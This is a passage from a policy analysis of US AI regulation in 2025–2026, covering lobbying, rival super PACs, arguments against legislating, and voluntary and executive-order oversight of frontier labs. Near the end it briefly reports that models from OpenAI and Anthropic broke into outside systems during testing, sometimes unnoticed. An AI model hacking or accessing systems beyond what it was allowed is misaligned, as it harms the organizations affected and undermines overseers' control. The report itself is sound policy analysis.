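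Much of this lobbying had little to do with frontier safety duties. Anthropic's filing lists children's online safety, chip exports, the electricity costs of data centers and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". Nvidia lobbied on issues including 6G networks and quantum computing. OpenAI's list is closer to frontier safety and includes cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. That protection would help with the joint industry standards that Lehane proposed in September.

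Companies don't have to break down their lobbying spending by subject. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject also doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision. So OpenAI's filing doesn't show whether its lobbyists pushed for the mandatory rules it was asking for in public.

### Two rival super PAC networks

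A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million.

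OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the network another $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) names them among its biggest donors. Because the Brockmans gave their own money, OpenAI could call for mandatory rules while its president helped pay for a campaign to keep regulation light.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. The strategy is to build a huge fund, punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

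Public First, the rival network, launched a few months later to support tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, including a $20 million donation that Reuters reported in July, on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a large gift can free an organization's other money for politics.

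The two networks spent similar amounts. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PAC spending, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. That total excludes the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

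#### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept a prominent critic out of Congress without gaining an ally there. The campaign also hurt the group's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

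#### Results in other races

Public First did better with two candidates who had written other state laws. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener of California, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and it backed Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Both won seats in the House. The table includes other races involving either network or Guardrails Alliance, a smaller pro-regulation group.

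| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, U.S. House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| California, U.S. House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, U.S. House, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
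| South Carolina, U.S. Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, general election | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| Florida, U.S. House | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary | Moskowitz won in November |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds (R) | Donalds won |

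Leading the Future has the better overall record, with 41 of its 48 congressional candidates winning, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The win rates therefore depend more on which candidates each network chose than on how much it helped them.

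Winning candidates don't always agree with the groups that helped them. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### Why safety groups and unions preferred no law

Some of the strongest objections to the June draft came from people who wanted more regulation. In the days before Trahan released it, the advocacy group ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First.

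Carson argued that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. He told Roll Call that state lawmakers had held technology companies accountable for two decades while Congress stalled. Part of his argument is that a state can strengthen a weak law the next year, but under a federal ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress to act again.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked more of the draft, praising its bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it because he thought states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

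The opponents of preemption include many groups whose main concern isn't catastrophic risk. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the draft's preemption of state laws, represent people who worry about their jobs or their rights. Duties to prevent a frontier model from causing a disaster that kills more than 50 people do little about an employer's hiring software or a chatbot that harms a child. If these groups feared that courts would read the preemption clause broadly, they had little to gain from the draft and potentially much to lose.

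Safety groups had more to gain from the federal duties. But California's and New York's frontier laws already gave them some of what they wanted, and the Illinois legislature had just passed a stricter one. They could also reasonably expect a better offer if Democrats won in November. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal that followed the election, in which the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models.

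Holding out is still risky, because state laws may not stay as strong as these groups hope. Lehane modeled his state strategy on data privacy, where industry lobbyists won near-identical laws in many states while Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to industry, particularly because they barred people from suing over violations. If AI legislation follows the same path, the groups that rejected the June draft could end up with weak state laws and no federal law. Illinois's audit requirement suggests this hasn't happened yet.

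### How much does money explain?

Public First claims to have outspent Leading the Future, so super PAC money can't all be on one side. Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" fairly describes some donors, but not the super PACs as a whole. Leading the Future wanted a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Congress has not passed one. Some of its donors may be content as long as there are no federal duties, but if money alone decided these fights, the industry should have won preemption by now.

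#### Votes and state laws

There is almost no evidence that money has changed votes in Congress, because neither chamber has held a final vote on a frontier safety bill. The closest comparison is the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium in July 2025, which the industry lost despite its lobbying. But Leading the Future launched a month later, so that vote can't show whether super PAC spending works.

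State legislatures have voted more often, and the industry has been better at changing their bills than at stopping them. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Calvin says OpenAI got a weaker law in New York by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it closer to California's. Lobbying probably shaped some details of these laws, though Calvin's account doesn't show that campaign money did.

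#### Access to the administration

Access is easier to document. OpenAI reported contacts with Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and State Departments in the third quarter. The evidence that access can change a decision comes from chip exports. Nvidia's Huang built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months. In December 2025, the administration then decided to allow sales of the company's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report.

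That relationship probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbying budget. Nvidia later had its most expensive quarter of lobbying in 2026, yet House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to this year's defense bill. A scandal involving Huang had weakened the company by then, so this isn't a clean test of lobbying's influence.

#### Control of the agenda

Money could have the most influence over which bills get a hearing or a floor vote, because a donor would need to persuade only a few people. Blocking a bill also takes fewer allies than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he said AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit.

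But nothing in the public record shows that donations led Speaker Johnson, Representative Guthrie or Senator Cruz to hold up a bill. They may have had other reasons, including their own views and Trump's opposition to new rules. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so inaction after a donation is weak evidence that the donation caused it.

The same caution applies to the other side. Public First supported Foushee in March, and she was one of the three leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission when it rejected the June draft. She may well have rejected the draft without that support.

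Technology donors also gave far more to other political causes than to the AI super PACs. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. This money may have earned the donors goodwill among the Republicans who controlled the congressional schedule. But such donors have interests in taxes, cryptocurrency and government contracts as well as AI, so there is no good way to tell how much AI safety influenced their giving.

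#### Fear of a super PAC

A super PAC can also deter members it never targets. Nobody can count how often this happens, because a member who quietly drops a bill to avoid losing as Bores did leaves no record. Still, Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence ban three months after Bores lost, and Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill on government review in November.

The election may have made members more afraid of voters than of the industry, as Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective predicted. Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group and has an interest in members believing this, but Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

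All of these judgments depend on visible spending. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this violated federal disclosure rules. The network finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and says it will spend again in 2028.

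## How strong are the arguments for waiting to legislate?

Many opponents of a federal safety law have money or power at stake, but they could still be right. Their main arguments concern China, the speed of the technology, existing law, the state of AI testing, the power of large companies, and free speech. Several of these are objections to particular bills rather than reasons to wait.

### The race with China

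When a reporter asked in September whether the AI industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, makes the case more fully, arguing that the country that develops and spreads AI fastest will win, so the United States should keep regulation light.

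The worry about China overtaking the United States is serious because the American lead is short. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants more regulation, says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a Chinese company took the lead, American safety rules would no longer cover the most capable models.

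But most of the proposed duties would barely slow developers down. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes staff time but doesn't require a pause in training. The government review in the American AI Security Act could delay each release by a month or two, though the developer could work on its next model in the meantime.

A mandatory pause between models could cause a much longer delay. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. If each wait delayed progress by the full 60 days, the total delay over three generations of models would be six months, which is the low end of the American lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait.

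Some duties might even protect the American lead over China. Lohn (2026) testified that the Chinese Communist Party treats hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without training it, so a rule requiring companies to secure their weights could easily be worth the expense.

It is harder to say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called the claim that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. According to an analysis summarized in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), China's progress depends closely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other.

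Some Chinese experts have rejected calls to slow AI development. At a recent forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese AI strategy institute, opposed letting powerful figures set the pace but called for mandatory incident reporting. The United States could probably adopt the same requirement without giving China any advantage.

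An op-ed on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, points out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has kept catching up. China has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, though no comprehensive AI law. Its example shows that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly, but not what a country would lose in a long pause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) goes further, arguing that AI's dangers to national security call for stronger regulation.

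Trump has also cited China as a reason to pass a law. In November 2025 he wrote that China would "easily catch us" unless the United States had "one Federal Standard", CFO Dive reported. That is a reason to replace state laws, and Congress could do so while imposing federal duties.

### What would preemption save?

CCIA, a critic of state laws, has tried to estimate what regulation costs, although the New York op-ed complains that such critics don't. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, with about $39 billion coming from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

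CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, based the tax figure on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group predicts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Wagener multiplied the extra GDP in each year by 17.3 percent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, and added up the results for the ten years.

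Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption, but Wagener counted the whole gain as a benefit of preemption. That makes sense only if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years while states kept their laws. He did argue that conflicting state laws could slow adoption "to a crawl", but businesses have kept adopting AI while states have been passing laws.

In the table, only the share of AI's gain that depends on preemption varies, while CCIA's procurement savings stay fixed. If that share is half, the extra tax revenue falls to about $281 billion and the total to about $320 billion.

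| Share of AI's economic gain that depends on preemption | Extra tax revenue | Procurement savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
| A quarter | $140 billion | $39 billion | $179 billion |
| A tenth | $56 billion | $39 billion | $95 billion |

The estimated procurement savings are uncertain too, because they depend on uniform rules raising AI adoption among professional services firms by 20 percent. If adoption rose by 10 percent, those savings would halve, and the total in the second row would be about $300 billion.

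CCIA's tax revenue estimate looks high next to a budget estimate from its own source, Penn Wharton. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers thought generative AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, but warned that it was too early to project the effect. Tax revenue and deficits are different measures, but CCIA's figure for one change in the law is still 50% larger than Penn Wharton's for all of generative AI.

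CCIA's estimate has also changed a lot. Six months earlier, its *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast. Even leaving preemption aside, nobody knows how much tax revenue AI will bring in. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), a Yale team found that federal revenue in 2030 would change little if AI raises growth slowly, but would be $216 billion higher if growth is rapid and workers' share of income falls. CCIA's estimate for that year is $47 billion.

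The estimate also has little to do with frontier safety. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that "AI legislation" covers everything from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. A law that requires a few developers to report incidents is unlikely to stop an accounting firm from using a chatbot. At most, the $600 billion estimate is an argument for something as broad as the 2025 moratorium.

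### A technology that changes faster than the law

Amodei wants legislation but has conceded much of the second argument for waiting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely, and that good policies were hard to design before anyone knew what AI's effects would be. A statute based on early guesses could regulate the wrong things for years. A fixed compute threshold, for example, would miss dangerous models that developers had trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

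David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody knows then what effects it will have. By the time those effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

People who want to wait usually stress that waiting brings better information, but waiting also makes the technology harder to control. Amodei's June essay says safety advocates responded to this dilemma by asking for policies that keep options open, such as transparency laws and data collection. These help the government learn about the technology without deciding too early how to control it. The essay "radical optionality", which LawAI describes, makes a similar case for governments that think AI could transform society.

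Congress can also make a statute easier to update by setting the basic duties itself and letting an agency revise the technical details, or by adding an end date that forces a new vote. A commentary from LawAI proposes dividing authority between Congress and the states step by step over several years, which would let lawmakers correct early mistakes. The FRONTIER Act leaves many details to Commerce Department rules, but the department couldn't lower the compute threshold, so the worry about outdated statutes is a fair criticism of that bill.

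The case for waiting was better in 2023, when much of the danger was still hypothetical. The incidents of 2026 have given Congress real examples to work from. Changing course has also become harder. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. A rule limiting AI's role in AI research would therefore disrupt far more work than it would have three years ago.

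### Do existing laws already cover the problem?

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, says that product liability and corporate responsibility laws already help hold AI developers accountable, MeriTalk reports. The task force plans to build its standards on existing criminal and civil law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. His former employer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argues in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that existing liability law is flexible and has adapted to new technologies before.

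Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the best version of the argument for relying on existing liability law in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find and fix dangers that no legislator thought of. Courts can apply existing doctrines on negligence, defective products and abnormally dangerous activities without waiting for Congress. Axios already counts a dozen lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or other harm.

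However, it is unclear how well these laws fit AI. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. Laws against hacking also fit poorly, because they usually require someone to have intended the break-in, and an AI agent may break into a system without anyone at the company intending it.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has too little reason to spend $500 million on preventing the disaster, even though society would gain.

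Lawmakers could impose strict liability, which would make AI companies liable for harm even when they weren't negligent. The idea is gaining support, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work and could discourage open-source AI. Strict liability also doesn't help when a company can't pay. Dean Ball, in *Where We Are Headed, Part II* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects that no company could carry the risk of everything its customers do with a general-purpose model. Strict liability for AI would generally be a new rule, so supporting it means admitting that the present law isn't enough.

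The administration seems to see gaps too. Kupor himself said that developers must test their products and tell the government when problems arise. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Product liability law mostly deals with harm after it has happened and doesn't give the government regular reports of near misses. A general duty to report them would almost certainly need a statute.

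### Tests and audits that don't exist yet

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, has a good point when he says lawmakers must decide what an AI audit measures before they require one. A bad audit can be worse than none if it convinces the public that a dangerous model is safe. Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy group, supports stronger federal rules, but Keith reports that at the December panel he too questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise to oversee AI.

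Financial auditing had a similar problem. Congress required audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but until 1939 American auditors didn't routinely check that a client's inventory existed. They started after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million in assets. The early audits gave investors false confidence, but auditors improved their methods while the requirement was in force.

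Some AI audits need less new science than others. An auditor can read records and interview staff to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is much harder to judge whether those tests would catch a model that could help build a biological weapon. Schruers suggested borrowing from established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but this would help more with checking records than with judging safety.

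Evaluators are also gaining experience. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had much the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to include such evaluators as well as testing and auditing. Congress could require access and records now and wait for better methods before requiring companies to pass a test to release a model.

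### Rules that favor large companies

Andreessen Horowitz warns that audits, impact assessments and forced disclosures burden start-ups, while their larger rivals can easily spare the time and money. This is a serious objection to laws that cover every AI developer, but a weak one to the FRONTIER Act, because just reaching the bill's compute threshold costs about $56 million at $2 an hour per chip. The framework and audit duties also apply only to developers above its revenue and spending thresholds.

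According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that if the rules cover only the leading laboratories, those companies will end up writing them and shutting out newcomers. Size thresholds don't answer this objection. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei's proposals do nothing to keep the officials who could shut down a model from misusing their power.

Short-lived orders, public reasons and court review can limit that power, and the FRONTIER Act includes all three to some degree. Preventing capture is harder, because the companies will know more than the regulator and can hire its best staff. But they have even more control when there is no law and they write their own policies. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself says big tech should not be trusted to regulate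 itself.

Law professor Zephyr Teachout makes a related argument from the left in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She objects that AI companies want a regulator of their own, protection from laws against collusion, and preemption of state laws. Congress could reject all three and still require incident reports.

### Free speech and forced disclosure

Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) presents the case as a preview of later constitutional challenges.

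On 4 March, a federal judge refused to block the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But LawAI reports that the judge said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and that he examined the law more closely than courts usually examine business disclosures. The case is now on appeal, and the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, has filed a brief supporting the law.

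Whether a frontier safety law survives in court probably depends on what it makes companies say and to whom. Courts are usually more tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts, such as the date of a break-in, than of laws that make it give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Courts might also block a requirement to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

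Confidential reports to a regulator should be safer from a First Amendment challenge, though a court could still ask whether the government needs them. Having Congress write the rules instead of the states wouldn't remove the problem, because the First Amendment binds both.

### What the arguments rule out

Of the arguments for waiting, only the argument that existing law is enough would apply to every new federal duty, and it fails if courts can't handle the largest disasters or get the information they need. The other arguments are mainly objections to certain ways of designing a law.

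| Argument | Federal designs it counts against | Does it count against voluntary audits? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Long pauses and slow approvals | Only if the audit delays development |
| Speed of the technology | Fixed thresholds and test methods | Less, because companies can change the method quickly |
| Existing law | Any new duty, if existing law really is enough | Partly, because audits would add less |
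| Immature tests | Release decisions that depend on an unproven test | Yes |
| Large companies | Costly duties for small developers, and rules the largest firms can shape | Yes, if companies choose and pay their auditors |
| Free speech | Duties to publish opinions about risk | No, if the company is free to refuse |

A narrow duty to report serious incidents confidentially would avoid most of these problems. It wouldn't delay a release, require a mature safety test or force a company to publish its opinions. Congress would still have to define an incident carefully and provide staff to read the reports.

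The doubts about audits apply equally to the Accord, whose signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. If nobody knows what an AI audit should measure, making the audit voluntary doesn't solve that problem. A company can drop a bad method sooner than Congress could amend a statute, but it can also drop a good method because the results are embarrassing.

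## How did voluntary agreements become the federal government's default?

The Biden White House presented its first voluntary AI commitments as temporary. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about safety, security and public trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced them alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

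Eight more companies made the same promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House now called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". It issued the executive order in October, but Congress has not passed the legislation.

Some of the promises were fairly concrete. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would also protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders report flaws, and publish what each system could and couldn't do. Other promises required very little, such as the one to develop AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, which the companies would have done anyway.

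Even the testing promise didn't specify a particular test or a result that would stop a release, so a company could find something alarming and still release the model without breaking the promise.

### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, turned part of the voluntary agreements into a legal duty. Biden didn't need a new vote in Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense.

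Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a powerful "dual-use" model. The company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the training from attackers, who held the model's weights, and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what it had done in response.

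Until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that later bills and state laws adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster that size could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed.

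Dunmore, the invented developer whose model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, would have had to start reporting while it was still planning the training run. But the reporting rule gave Commerce only information, so the department couldn't have used it to stop the release even if Dunmore had reported terrible test results.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the regulation when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order the same day. The reporting duty ended with the order, because the Defense Production Act allowed presidents to ask for such reports but didn't require them to. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

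### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In November 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test new models before and after release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The change was smaller than the new name suggested, since CAISI still tests models by agreement with their developers, mostly for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models.

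In 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier AI laboratories to test models before release, according to Lawfare. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that were already taking part in June.

CAISI needs these agreements because no statute gives it power over developers. It can ask for a model, test it and tell the company what it found, but it can't make a company sign an agreement, hand over a model, wait for the results or fix a problem. A company that disliked one set of results could withhold its next model from testing, which gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

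It has also had little money for the job. In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a "large" developer would spend about $333 million a year on AI, about 33 times that limit.

### The order Trump signed on the second attempt

By the spring of 2026, some administration officials were talking about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides which drugs companies may sell. The order they drafted was much milder. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives in the Oval Office, but canceled the event a few hours before.

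There are several accounts of why the executive order was first shelved. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the order, but then told Trump that voluntary vetting could work as a licensing system in practice and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

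Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune's (2026) article on the eventual signing. Gizmodo mentions reports of another reason, that the top chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Their absence can't be the only reason, because the text had changed by the time Trump signed it on 2 June.

The order hadn't changed much, though. *Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The government's maximum period of early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary also joined the list of officials the agencies must consult.

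The May draft ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", in a clause that Lennett and Gizmodo both quote, and the signed order has the same clause. The Next Web and others have wrongly described the draft as a plan for mandatory testing. Some people did push privately for a mandatory system, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but they had lost that argument before the draft leaked.

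#### How the 30-day review works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to design a three-stage review. First, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities. Second, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Third, the developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses early.

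The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not necessarily before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 July and sell it from September, the government could have it from 1 June. If the developer released the model straight to the public, it isn't clear when the 30 days would begin.

The review also covers only hacking capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. The NSA leads the benchmarking, while NIST, which contains CAISI, is consulted only through the Commerce Secretary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* warns that competition between agencies over who leads which work could undermine the order.

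The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, a deadline that Latham & Watkins (2026) calculated as 1 August. The order's outline of the framework is public, but the benchmark and threshold are classified. The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, the names of participating companies or the results of any review. Outsiders therefore have no official way to check how many models the NSA has examined or whether a company has ever delayed a release because of a review.

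#### Could a voluntary review become mandatory?

Sacks's fear was reasonable. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues, from the other side of the debate, that the order creates the framework for a mandatory system while forbidding one.

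Gottheimer and Lawler have since proposed the American AI Security Act, which would make a similar NSA review compulsory and extend it beyond cyberattacks.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it gave officials more ways to control AI companies under the pretense that participation was voluntary. Both criticisms could be right if officials use informal pressure for purposes other than safety.

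### What the six companies signed in September

The Accord fits on one page. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the people who signed it with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the first group in 2023, did not sign.

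Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full.

The first layer is a set of internal controls, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise was an obvious response to incidents over the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, some of the affected organizations never noticed.

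The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who also checks whether the controls work. The fourth is a committee of independent board members who receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company acts on the findings.

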